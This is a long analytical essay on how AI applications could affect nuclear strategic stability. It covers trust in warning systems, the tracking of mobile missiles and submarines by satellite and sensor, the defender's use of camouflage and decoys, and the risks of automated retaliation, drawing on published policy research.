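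Trinkunas and Lin report that the roundtable's contributors are pessimistic overall about the short to medium term. If they are right, the helpful applications may be few or slow to arrive. Premise 3 would still hold, because one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that AI always destabilises, and software that catches a false alarm would be one. But premise 3 gives no reason to expect the good and bad effects to balance.

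### The same technology in different hands

Chyba supports premise 4 with two historical cases, neither of which involves AI. One compares missiles with multiple warheads in silos to those on submarines. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a side that fires everything will destroy 50 enemy missiles and have none left, while its enemy still has 50, so neither side has a reason to strike first.

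If each missile now carries ten warheads, a side can attack all 100 silos with 200 warheads, which takes only 20 missiles. A successful attack destroys 1,000 enemy warheads and leaves the attacker with 800. Both sides can work this out, and each knows the other can too, so a crisis becomes much more frightening even though neither has built any new missiles.

If both sides put the same missiles on submarines that nobody can find, the attacker's 200 warheads have no targets and the advantage of striking first disappears. But if only one side has hidden submarines, its warheads are safe and can still strike the other side's silos. The benefit also lasts only as long as the submarines stay hidden. Each one carries many missiles, so if an enemy learned to find them, they would be even more tempting targets than silos.

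Chyba's other case is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy introduced in 1917 and for a long time regarded mainly as a scout for its battleships. The navies of Japan and the United States, which Chyba calls upstarts, saw that carriers could change the nature of sea power and used them accordingly. Carriers upset the naval order only after a navy had built enough of them and worked out how to use them. An observer in 1920 who judged their importance by British practice would have been wrong.

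The carrier case has limits as evidence about strategic stability. It predates the nuclear age, and it concerns the size of an effect, not its direction, since no state's use of carriers made the old naval order more stable. It is still a good warning about AI, because a state that leads in a technology may not be the first to find its most disruptive use.

Missile defence comes closest to having opposite effects at the same time. Chyba suggests that American interceptors might be stabilising with respect to North Korea, which has very few long-range missiles. If the interceptors can stop most of them, North Korea has less to gain by firing. China could fear that the United States would destroy most Chinese missiles on the ground in a first strike, then use the same interceptors to shoot down the few that remain. China might then build more missiles or keep them on higher alert. Donald Trump's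 "Golden Dome" plan, announced in January 2025, would greatly expand American air and missile defences, which gives China more reason for concern.

The claim about North Korea in this example is weaker than the claim about China. North Korea could reason as China does, and with more cause, because its arsenal is smaller. Missile defence stabilises the relationship with North Korea if the main danger is a deliberate North Korean attack, but destabilises it if the main danger is that North Korea fires early because it expects to be disarmed. So the effect depends on which route to nuclear war an analyst thinks most likely, as well as on who owns the interceptors and whose missiles they face.

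### How the effect may change over time

Premise 4 also includes timing, which Horowitz models. He thinks the danger depends on the gap between how well an application works and how well its users believe it works, and that this gap tends to pass through three periods.

At first, users are overconfident: they expect more of a new technology than it can deliver and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. This is worrying in missile warning. Because there have been hardly any real nuclear attacks, developers would have to train a detection program on simulated ones, and an operator who trusted it completely might not look for its mistakes. Horowitz adds that leaders who overrate their AI surveillance might take more risks in a crisis.

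A *trust gap* may follow, in which earlier disappointments or accidents leave people wary of the technology even though it has since improved. Horowitz compares this with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In nuclear warning, officers could disregard a good system that would have exposed a false alarm or given them more time to think.

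With enough experience, users reach *calibration*, where their trust roughly matches what the system can do. Horowitz regards this as the safest period and thinks training can help users reach it sooner. Operators who understand an algorithm's limits are less likely to trust it blindly, even when it is new.

The model is a sketch, not a result drawn from data. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the early hype, as DVD players did, and that an accident can reverse adoption. He even thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because slightly suspicious officers would keep checking. The model allows so many exceptions that it would be hard to find a history that contradicts it. It is also hard to predict how long a period will last. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher expected it to take about forty-five years for an algorithm to do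 mathematical research by itself, but it took less than ten.

A bigger limitation is that the model treats error as the danger. This suits warning systems, but a system for finding an enemy's missiles is most dangerous when it is right and its owner knows it. For that kind of application, calibration could be the worst of the three periods, because an attacker would have justified confidence in a first strike. Horowitz seems to accept this elsewhere in the article. He writes that some applications would probably undermine second-strike forces if they worked as well as strategists imagine, and that slower progress in them would be better for stability. The passage of time therefore affects stability differently depending on the application, as one would expect from premise 3.

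### Do secure states take fewer risks?

Horowitz's main hypothesis is that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems. The reasoning is that AI can give a nuclear force more speed and endurance but make it somewhat less reliable. A state that already trusts its ability to retaliate has little need for the speed and a lot to lose from an error, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept the risk of error.

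Horowitz notes that senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially because of its nuclear mission. Russia has shown more interest in nuclear weapons without crews. Vladimir Putin spoke in 2018 of an underwater vehicle, now known as Poseidon, that would carry a massive nuclear charge, although experts dispute how far the project has got. Horowitz expects that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also find automation relatively tempting.

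Russia is an awkward example because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world. Horowitz attributes its interest to the weakness of its conventional forces compared with America's, which is different from doubt about its second strike. His rival explanation is that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and software could reduce the number of people who might disobey an order to fire. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so this explanation fits them just as well.

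A state may automate retaliation defensively, because it fears losing its leaders, but it may also have an offensive motive. Another passage in War on the Rocks describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Automation might make the threat more believable, because carrying it out would no longer depend on a leader's willingness. A state with very secure forces could want such a system, which is the opposite of what Horowitz predicts.

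To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to know how confident leaders were before they adopted a system. Warhead counts are a poor substitute, since the Soviet Union had an enormous arsenal when it developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for ensuring retaliation. According to most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and received no response from the General Staff, though scholars disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. Perimeter fits the hypothesis only if "second-strike capability" includes the ability to give the order as well as the weapons to carry it out. This broader reading seems reasonable, and Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* likewise warns that countries with vulnerable command systems may take risky steps to protect their arsenals. But it makes the hypothesis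 harder to check, because fear of decapitation is much less visible than a shortage of missiles.

Researchers would also need cases where the rival explanations predict different behavior. China may become one, because it is expanding its nuclear forces while its political system stays much the same. If Horowitz is right, China should become less willing to take risks with AI as it grows more confident that its forces would survive. If distrust of soldiers is the main cause, a larger arsenal should make no difference. A sudden loss of confidence would be even more informative, for example if a state discovered that a rival had been following its submarines. Researchers could then see whether that state began to automate decisions previously left to officers.

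Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to agree that humans must control nuclear launches, but public promises are weak evidence for testing this hypothesis. France, Britain, the United States and China have all stated that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. The first three fit his expectation fairly well. China fits less clearly, because it has worried for years about whether its forces would survive an American attack. But as Perry World House points out, governments find it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches missiles on its own, and they have not yet made formal commitments. More useful evidence would include whether a state cuts the number of officers who check alarms, what error rates it accepts in tests, and whether commanders in exercises ever overrule the software. States keep most of this secret, so historians may have to test the hypothesis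 first on Cold War automation, whose archives are at least partly open.

### Is technology the cause?

All four premises treat AI as a cause of changes in stability, but the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge doubts that technology usually plays this role. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she examined three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that new technology was the main cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. More often, technology was an intervening variable, a link between a cause and its result. Leaders wanted to be able to escalate for political or military reasons and looked for technology that would let them.

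South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* summarises her example of MC 48, a NATO strategy from 1954. NATO threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary. As the technology improved, policymakers became more cautious about escalating. If better weapons had been driving the threats, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved, but they diminished.

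Talmadge (2023) presented a preliminary finding from later work in a talk, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*. She found that where new technology and escalation were connected, policymakers had usually created the connection on purpose rather than by mistake or accident. She acknowledged that this is hard to study because it means estimating the effect of technology that does not yet exist on a kind of war that almost never happens.

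In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) raises a related objection. He wants to bring geopolitics back into the subject and doubts that new technology will outweigh it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* applies the same idea to AI and concludes that the use of nuclear weapons will always ultimately depend on political decisions.

Much of this is compatible with the argument from applications, because an intervening variable can still make a difference. If leaders want the option of a disarming strike and only AI can find the targets, AI has not caused that wish. But a war that depended on such a strike could not happen without AI. The claim that a technology's effect depends on its adopters' purposes is also a version of premise 4.

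Her findings are a weaker guide to accidents. A few Cold War cases, none of which ended in nuclear war, can show that leaders often chose their risks, but not that a machine will never mislead a leader who has no wish to escalate. Danger can also arise without anyone intending it. Talmadge herself has argued that a conventional war with the United States could threaten China's ability to retaliate and lead it to fear, reasonably, that an attack on its nuclear forces was coming. China might then see limited nuclear escalation as its least bad option. The pressure would come partly from what American weapons can reach, whatever Washington intends. Some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and non-nuclear brigades (Acton 2018), which is a reason to take this scenario seriously.

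The balance may also differ between regions. South Asian Voices finds that Talmadge's account fits much of the history of India and Pakistan. Pakistan's 1999 Kargil operation used a plan that predated its nuclear tests, and in 2019 India launched airstrikes into Pakistan without the advanced Rafale fighter that its prime minister later said he had missed. But the two countries share a contested border and trust each other very little, so a modest improvement on one side could frighten the other more than it would have frightened a Cold War superpower an ocean away.

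The objection does weaken the case for judging AI by its application alone. The description "AI that finds mobile missiles" leaves out why a state wants it. One state might buy the software to look for North Korean launchers, and another might buy the same software to make nuclear war winnable. Their rivals would be right to treat the two states differently if they could tell which was which.

### Organisations rather than applications

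In a 2026 paper, Perry World House makes a different criticism of the usual discussion of AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that AI's military consequences "run through organizations rather than through the capabilities of any individual model". Militaries gain from technology mostly by fitting it into training, doctrine and routine. Horowitz directs the centre, so the paper is best read as developing his own position, not as independent support for it.

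The claim is partly consistent with premise 4, and the British carriers illustrate it well. But it also suggests that variation between applications may be the wrong thing to study. A military that trains its operators badly, punishes officers for raising doubts and buys software it has not tested will probably misuse its warning systems, intelligence tools and drones alike. A careful military will tend to use all three carefully. If so, which military uses an AI system might be a better guide to its effect on stability than what the system does.

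Both kinds of variation are probably real, and they affect different dangers. Good organisation can prevent a false alarm from becoming a launch, which reduces the risk of war by mistake. But it cannot reassure a rival whose missiles the software is good at finding, and may well increase that rival's fear of a deliberate first strike, because a competent military is better able to act on the information.

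### Whether "it depends" predicts anything

A sceptic can accept every premise and still object that the conclusion is useless. If AI's effect depends on the application, the owner, the target, the date and the organisation, then supporters of the argument can cite these conditions to explain any crisis that follows a state's adoption of AI, whether it ends well or badly.

This complaint is correct about the bare conclusion that AI has no single effect. That conclusion rules out some careless claims, such as that more military AI always means less stability, but it doesn't forecast anything. Forecasts require claims about which conditions matter and how, and the literature contains some. Grauer describes a formal model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which growing investment in cyber weapons first favours attackers and later favours defenders. They expect that drone swarms could follow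 the same pattern, but that precision-guided missiles would mostly continue to favour attackers. Jacquelyn Schneider, in the same collection, argues that crises are more dangerous when states depend on centralised networks that an enemy can disable, and safer when the networks are spread out. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that new military technology is more likely to strengthen defences if it spreads alongside arms control that limits the qualities of weapons as well as their numbers.

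Each of these claims could turn out to be false, unlike the bare statement that AI's effect "depends". The sceptic is right that analysts must name their conditions beforehand, since they can always find one afterwards that explains the result. For software that finds missile launchers, the four premises lead to fairly definite expectations. The software should worry North Korea before it worries Russia, which can hide its launchers in a far larger territory, and it should worry Russia more than Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. It should worry all three less if the satellites that supply its pictures pass over only occasionally. If British planners turned out to be as alarmed by it as North Korean ones, part of the argument would be wrong.

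## Finding mobile missiles and submarines

How much North Korea or Russia should fear software that finds mobile missile launchers depends partly on how well it would work. Chyba considers a system in which a great many satellites watch the roads that a rival's mobile missiles use, and AI sorts the images fast enough to follow each launcher after it leaves its base. If the system worked, moving the missiles would no longer protect them, and a first strike could disarm their owner.

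An attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a missile launcher, track it, pass its location to a weapon and hit the launcher before it drives away. If any step fails, the launcher survives. AI helps a lot with some of these steps and hardly at all with others.

### From detection to strike

Detection depends mostly on the sensor. Cameras in orbit need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and software cannot find a truck in an image if clouds hid it from the camera. Over land, cameras have both daylight and a clear enough sky for only about 30 percent of all hours, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. An attacker who wants to disarm a rival also has to see all the targets at about the same time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four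 were visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode, synthetic aperture radar, combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path into a detailed still picture. The other, ground moving target indication (GMTI), picks out vehicles by the small change in frequency that their motion gives to the echo. GMTI is difficult from orbit because the satellite travels at several kilometres a second, so its own motion changes the frequency far more than a truck's does.

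AI helps most with identification, because no team of human analysts could examine so many images in time. But the software has to be extremely accurate. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a program that mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every true one, which implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. A second look with a sharper sensor would remove many of the false targets, but it would take time.

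A program that is accurate in testing may also be less accurate in a war. The US Air Force tested a target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent. It failed because the test images differed from the training images. Image recognition has improved greatly since Defense One reported the trial in 2021, but an attacker will still have few pictures showing how an enemy disguises its launchers in wartime.

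Continuous tracking would avoid much of this difficulty, since an attacker who has followed a vehicle from the gate of a missile base already knows what it is. But if the attacker loses track of the vehicle at a busy junction, they have to identify it again. AI can help by predicting which way the vehicle went and matching it with one that appears later. Once the launcher is found, AI can also help send its location more quickly to whoever controls the weapons.

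AI helps much less with the strike itself. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive a new aim point in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. Current ballistic missile warheads also cannot change course after their release, about ten minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles could manoeuvre towards an updated location if engineers found a way to protect the signal from interference, but over long ranges they would arrive only three to six minutes sooner than a ballistic missile on a standard trajectory.

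The attacker can instead spread warheads over all the places the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes several to a dozen warheads per launcher if the launcher is confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if it can use many roads or drive across country. AI might narrow the area by predicting the driver's route, but it cannot shorten the attacking missile's flight time.

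### How many launchers would survive

Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a chance *p* of locating each one and a chance *k* of destroying each one it locates. The expected number of surviving launchers is 100(1 − *pk*).

| Case | Calculation | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5, *k* = 0.8 | 100(1 − 0.5 × 0.8) | 60 |
| *p* = 0.9, *k* = 0.8 | 100(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) | 28 |
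| *p* = 0.99, *k* = 0.8 | 100(1 − 0.99 × 0.8) | about 21 |
| *p* = 0.9, and movement lowers *k* to 0.4 | 100(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) | 64 |
| *p* = 0.9, *k* = 0.8, with decoys | 100(1 − 0.9 × ⅓ × 0.8) | 76 |
| *p* = 0.9, *k* = 0.4, with decoys | 100(1 − 0.9 × ⅓ × 0.4) | 88 |

The decoy cases assume three convincing decoys for each launcher. The attacker then locates 360 objects, of which 90 are real launchers, and has enough weapons for only 120. If it cannot tell launchers from decoys, it attacks about 30 real launchers.

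Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lets the attacker destroy 32 more launchers, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 7. Even perfect detection would leave 20 launchers, because *k* would still be 0.8. So AI that only finds launchers soon stops helping the attacker much unless the attacker's weapons also improve.

If *p* and *k* both reached 0.99, the expected number of survivors would fall to about 2. An attacker would still have only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, assuming each one's fate is independent. Against a force of 20 launchers, the same attacker would have a 67 percent chance of destroying every one. This and North Korea's smaller territory are two reasons why Chyba expects such a system to become credible against North Korea before it does against Russia or China.

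The assumption that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others is doubtful, since one disguise could save dozens of launchers and one intelligence breakthrough could expose dozens to attack. The expected number of survivors would stay the same, but the actual number would be much harder to predict, which should worry an attacker who cannot tolerate a bad outcome.

### Earlier estimates

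Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, asked whether the DF-31, a Chinese long-range missile carried on a large truck, could survive a US strike by driving around if the United States knew its location when firing. Li separately asked whether the United States could know that location.

On the first question, Li assumed 20 launchers, already moving, and an American submarine-launched missile that arrived in 14 minutes. A launcher moving at *v* km/h covers 0.23*v* kilometres in that time. At China's average road density, then 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, a circle of that radius contains 0.17π(0.23*v*)² kilometres of road. A 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, so it covers about 5.75 kilometres of road. Dividing the length of road in the circle by the length each warhead covers gives roughly 0.0049*v*² warheads per launcher.

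Because the formula squares the speed, an attacker needs four times as many warheads against a launcher that drives twice as fast. It needs 2 warheads at 20 km/h, 8 at 40 km/h and 40 at 90 km/h. A very dense road network doubles these figures. Even so, the worst case for the attacker was 80 warheads for each of 20 launchers, or 1,600 in total, which was fewer than the 1,632 warheads of the right type that the United States had on its submarines. Li concluded that mobility alone would not save the missiles.

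On the second question, he was much more favourable to China. He examined a planned American system of 21 radar satellites, each able to watch a given point for about 13 minutes, and found three ways to escape it:

- *Blocked views.* On a road beside three-storey buildings, a satellite would have less than a one in four chance of seeing the launcher. On a road with trees on both sides, it would have almost none.
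- *Driving across the line of sight.* GMTI measures only motion towards or away from the radar. A truck driving straight at 20 km/h could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds when it crossed the radar's line of sight, and a turn at a busy junction could hide it among other vehicles.
- *Radar stealth.* A flat-sided cover over the truck would reflect much of the radar beam away from the satellite. To keep the same coverage, the United States would need 50 satellites if the cover cut the truck's radar reflection to a fifth, 200 if it cut it to a fiftieth, and 2,139 if it reached the theoretical limit of a thousandth.

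Li's two answers together mean that China's mobile missiles depended almost entirely on hiding. Some of his assumptions are now out of date. He expected China to have about 20 such missiles and no effective missile-warning system for ten to fifteen years, but China has since expanded its forces and worked on launch on warning. By his formulas, attacking 100 launchers moving at 40 km/h would take 800 to 1,600 warheads, roughly half to all of what New START allowed the United States to deploy.

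*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled the contest in more detail. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated simulations of how often each would detect launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and how many warheads it would take to cover the possible positions. A system able to track the launchers would need 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. It would also be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. MacDonald therefore thought current or future radar satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

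Fetter and Sankaran reach a similar but more guarded conclusion. They cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office of a 21-satellite radar system that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have taken detailed pictures of a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have required 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each additional one. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable adversary should be able to defeat persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that governments will trust those methods enough not to build more nuclear weapons as well.

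### What has changed since

About 2,100 active satellites were orbiting Earth in August 2019, shortly before Chyba wrote. By April 2024, SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites. Starlink provides internet access and does not photograph the ground, but it shows that a company can mass-produce satellites and launch them by the thousand. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, according to Fetter and Sankaran.

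Radar satellites have become cheaper too. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, between 1/200 and 1/100 of the price of the satellites in the 2007 study. But each one can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of those could, so by this rough measure the price of scanning a square kilometre has fallen by half at most.

But many small satellites can observe more often and from more directions, which weakens two of Li's escape methods. A row of trees may block one satellite's view but not that of another overhead, and a truck cannot drive at right angles to the lines of sight of several satellites at once. Li recognised that the United States could respond by launching more satellites, but thought this would be too expensive. His stealth cover would remain more effective than the other two methods, because small satellites have weaker radars and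 so need a stronger reflection to detect a target.

Destroying the satellites has also become a less promising defence. In a 2025 study of the military balance in space between the United States and China, Burdette finds that constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites are making American space systems more resilient. The study is about a war over Taiwan, not the tracking of nuclear missiles, but in both cases an attacker must disable a network, and shooting down one satellite does little.

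Image analysis has probably changed most since these estimates appeared. In 2024 Fetter and Sankaran repeated a 2020 forecast that progress in deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would become too expensive to sustain, but progress has remained rapid. A lack of software able to sort the images is therefore a weaker reason than it was to doubt that mobile missiles can be found. Sensors, countermeasures and missile flight times are now the more important limits.

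### Satellites for aircraft and satellites for trucks

Most of the money in several large contracts the United States awarded in 2026 is for tracking aircraft, though the contracts could easily be mistaken for a system to hunt mobile missiles. The biggest is a $4.16 billion award to SpaceX. Space Systems Command announced it in *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*, which projects a constellation by 2028. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the award on 29 May and described the targets as aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. The Space Force has also requested $7 billion for the programme in the 2027 fiscal year.

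Three smaller contracts, worth $615 million together, followed in August. They went to Rocket Lab, STR and a company that the Space Force did not name (Bennet, 2026, *USSF Awards 2nd Task Order to Advance SB-AMTI Program*). Novelly (2026), in *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*, presents them as insurance against relying on SpaceX alone.

Space Systems Command's *Securing the Ultimate High Ground* describes using AI in this programme to filter out clutter and find targets in large streams of data. But a missile truck is harder to follow than an aircraft. An aircraft's speed makes its motion easier for radar to detect, and it has far fewer look-alikes around it. A launcher may move slowly along a wooded road among thousands of other trucks.

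The ground-tracking effort is a separate project of the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds American spy satellites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*, the NRO has put nearly 200 small satellites into orbit since 2024, and they are meant to provide a foundation for GMTI. This number is not comparable to MacDonald's minimum of 50, because MacDonald was counting radar satellites able to track launchers, while the NRO's satellites carry a variety of equipment, including communications and imaging payloads.

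In 2025 a Space Force general said that the first true GMTI satellites would launch within a year. A spokesperson then told Breaking Defense (2025) that the first dedicated ones would not launch until 2028, and that the earlier satellites could support the mission but were built mainly for other missions. Defense Daily reports that a 2025 spending bill provided up to $2.2 billion for satellites that track aircraft and $100 million for those that track ground vehicles. This gap may overstate the priority given to tracking aircraft, because much of the NRO's budget is secret.

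It is still unclear how many ground-tracking satellites the United States will build. In Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*, the NRO's deputy director says the number depends on how often commanders need to look at their targets. A general following a column of tanks can tolerate gaps of several minutes between looks, but an attacker trying to follow every launcher in a large country can't. If the United States began buying enough satellites to close those gaps over Russian or Chinese missile bases, it would be much stronger evidence of a counterforce purpose than the aircraft contracts are.

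Other recent steps could serve either mission. In July the Space Force gave SpaceX $1.6 billion for 18 launches of "sensing and targeting satellites", according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026). By September the Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* (2026).

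### Why the sea is harder

Better data analysis helps less at sea, because most sensors collect very little data about a submarine unless they are close to it. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the surface waves a submarine makes. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a shallow, fast-moving submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew exactly where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots, 100 metres down, would make no detectable waves.

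Magnetic sensors have a short range. A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it ten times farther away. An ordinary magnetic sensor might detect a well-protected missile submarine at a few hundred metres, and a superconducting one, which is a thousand times more sensitive, at a few kilometres. AI could help to separate the submarine's signal from natural changes in the Earth's field, which are far larger. But even if software made a sensor a thousand times more sensitive in practice, its range would grow only tenfold.

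American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. Watching all of it continuously would take millions of floating platforms with sensors that reach 5 kilometres. Sweeping it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones. In the day between sweeps, a submarine moving at only 5 knots could travel about 220 kilometres.

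Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so an underwater drone must either surface to report what it has found or send a slow message by sound. Batteries also limit its speed and endurance. Fetter and Sankaran assume in their estimate that drones travel at 12 km/h. A nuclear-powered submarine can move about three times as fast, although it makes more noise at that speed. Sensors are more useful in narrow straits that submarines have to pass through, where a modest number could cover the whole width.

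Sound travels much farther than magnetic effects, and low-frequency noise can cross an ocean. The US Navy used sound to find Soviet submarines in the Cold War, and that history is the best evidence against assuming that hidden forces are safe. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that the United States became much better at tracking both submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars had believed. Hydrophones on the seabed picked up noisy Soviet submarines on their way to the open ocean, and quieter American submarines could then follow them. The Soviet navy seems to have learned how exposed it was partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold it secrets. It later built quieter submarines and kept many of them close to home.

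Long and Green's history is compatible with Fetter and Sankaran's physics because they concern different kinds of search. Fetter and Sankaran calculate whether sensors of a given range could search a whole ocean. The American agencies in Long and Green's history rarely had to do that, because they knew the ports, the usual routes and the sounds of individual submarines. AI is well suited to combining many such clues. A country whose submarines are noisy, or leave port through narrow waters, should therefore worry more than the calculations for a quiet submarine in the open ocean suggest. Most Western analysts put China in this group.

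The record on land is more mixed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles for weeks, but a survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. That search was largely improvised, whereas American intelligence had studied Soviet launchers for years. Long and Green show most convincingly that a state may not know when a rival has learned to find its forces. They don't show that a rival could find and destroy nearly all of them on the same day, which nobody tried in the Cold War.

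### AI for the side that hides

The defender can also use AI. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so software could plan routes that keep a launcher under trees or cloud when one passes overhead. Li suggested in 2007 that China choose routes and times this way, though he thought predictions of satellite positions were not yet reliable enough for the most precise manoeuvres. Larger constellations leave fewer gaps, which makes planning harder and good software more valuable.

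Disguise may be cheaper than building realistic decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that, even with the sharpest satellite pictures, nobody could have picked it out among the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. They expect generative AI, which produces realistic text, images and signals, to help hide radio transmitters in a similar way. A state could surround each real transmitter with hundreds of cheap ones sending messages that eavesdroppers would struggle to tell from genuine traffic.

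A defender can also exploit image-recognition software's tendency to misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to see. Changes that fool one program often fool others, so a defender could develop them on a substitute program without seeing the attacker's software. In 2020 one team defeated 13 recently proposed protections against such changes. Most of these experiments used digital images, although some researchers have altered real objects such as stop signs. Painting a truck to deceive several kinds of sensor from every angle and in all weather would be much harder.

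In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation makes the fullest argument that AI will favour the hider. He argues that an attacker's AI, however capable, has to work from evidence that the defender can conceal or falsify. The defender can use its own AI to work out what evidence the attacker's system relies on, and then fake it. The attacker might end up confident in a detailed but false picture. The calculation for 100 launchers supports Geist on one point, since the attacker fails if even a few launchers survive.

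The main objection to Geist's argument is that the defender cannot test its deceptions against the real system. It has to guess which sensors and programs the attacker uses, and heat, weight on a soft road or accompanying guards may expose a launcher that looks right on camera. A state with little technical expertise may guess badly, although Fetter and Sankaran note that Russia or China could help North Korea. The argument is therefore stronger for the major powers than for the states whose forces are easiest to find.

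Hiding forces well can also conflict with deterring an attack. Li wants China to move its missiles in peacetime to show that it can escape American tracking, because an attacker that does not know about a countermeasure may strike, wrongly believing it will succeed. But every demonstration gives the attacker new images for training its software. Fetter and Sankaran expect states to hold back some countermeasures for wartime, which would leave the attacker unsure how well its system works. That uncertainty deters a cautious leader, but an overconfident one may ignore it.

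### Why an imperfect system can still be dangerous

A state that relies on mobile missiles can't wait for proof that an enemy has learned to track them, because the proof might be a successful attack. Chyba therefore thinks a surveillance system would probably be destabilising even if it had serious flaws. He adds that openly building the satellites for another purpose may not help, because rivals could assume that the stated purpose was false or that a later government would change it. Rivals may react this way to the American aircraft-tracking satellites, especially since these will use AI to pick targets out of clutter and will belong to the same armed service that is developing the ground-tracking system.

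The danger comes largely from how the threatened state responds. Chyba expects decoys to make a first strike harder, which is stabilising, although they also make it harder to count missiles for arms control. Jamming or blinding the satellites is riskier, since their owner may mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. A state might also adopt launch on warning for its mobile missiles, which would give up the main advantage of their mobility.

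Fetter and Sankaran identify a further danger that requires no continuous tracking. If satellites can detect a state preparing to move its missiles out of their bases, an enemy that thinks war is coming may want to attack before they disperse. The state would then have a reason to disperse them earlier, perhaps at the first sign of trouble, which could itself alarm its enemy. AI would only have to recognise unusual activity at a few known bases, which is much easier than following trucks across a country.

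Direct evidence for these reactions is limited. In a joint statement in 2022, Russia and China condemned the American combination of missile defence and precise non-nuclear weapons meant for "disarming strikes". At least in public, then, they take the general threat seriously, though governments also have political reasons to complain about a rival's weapons. There is no well-documented case yet of a state raising the alert level of its missiles because of AI-aided tracking, and China's build-up has several other possible causes.

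In 2007 Li argued that if China trusted its ability to hide its missiles, it could move them without their warheads, keep the warheads somewhere safe and bring the two together only when necessary. If American officials convinced China that their radar satellites could follow every launcher, it might have to move the missiles with their warheads attached. An accident or theft could then involve a nuclear weapon, and China would run that risk even if the American claims were false.

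## Early warning and advice to leaders in a crisis

A state that plans to fire its missiles on warning needs the warning to be right. AI can enter nuclear command and control at three points: detecting a launch, presenting leaders with options, and carrying out or threatening retaliation. Better detection could prevent a false alarm from starting a war. AI advice could make leaders more or less cautious, depending on the model and the question. Automated retaliation might deter an attack, but it also removes chances to stop a mistake.

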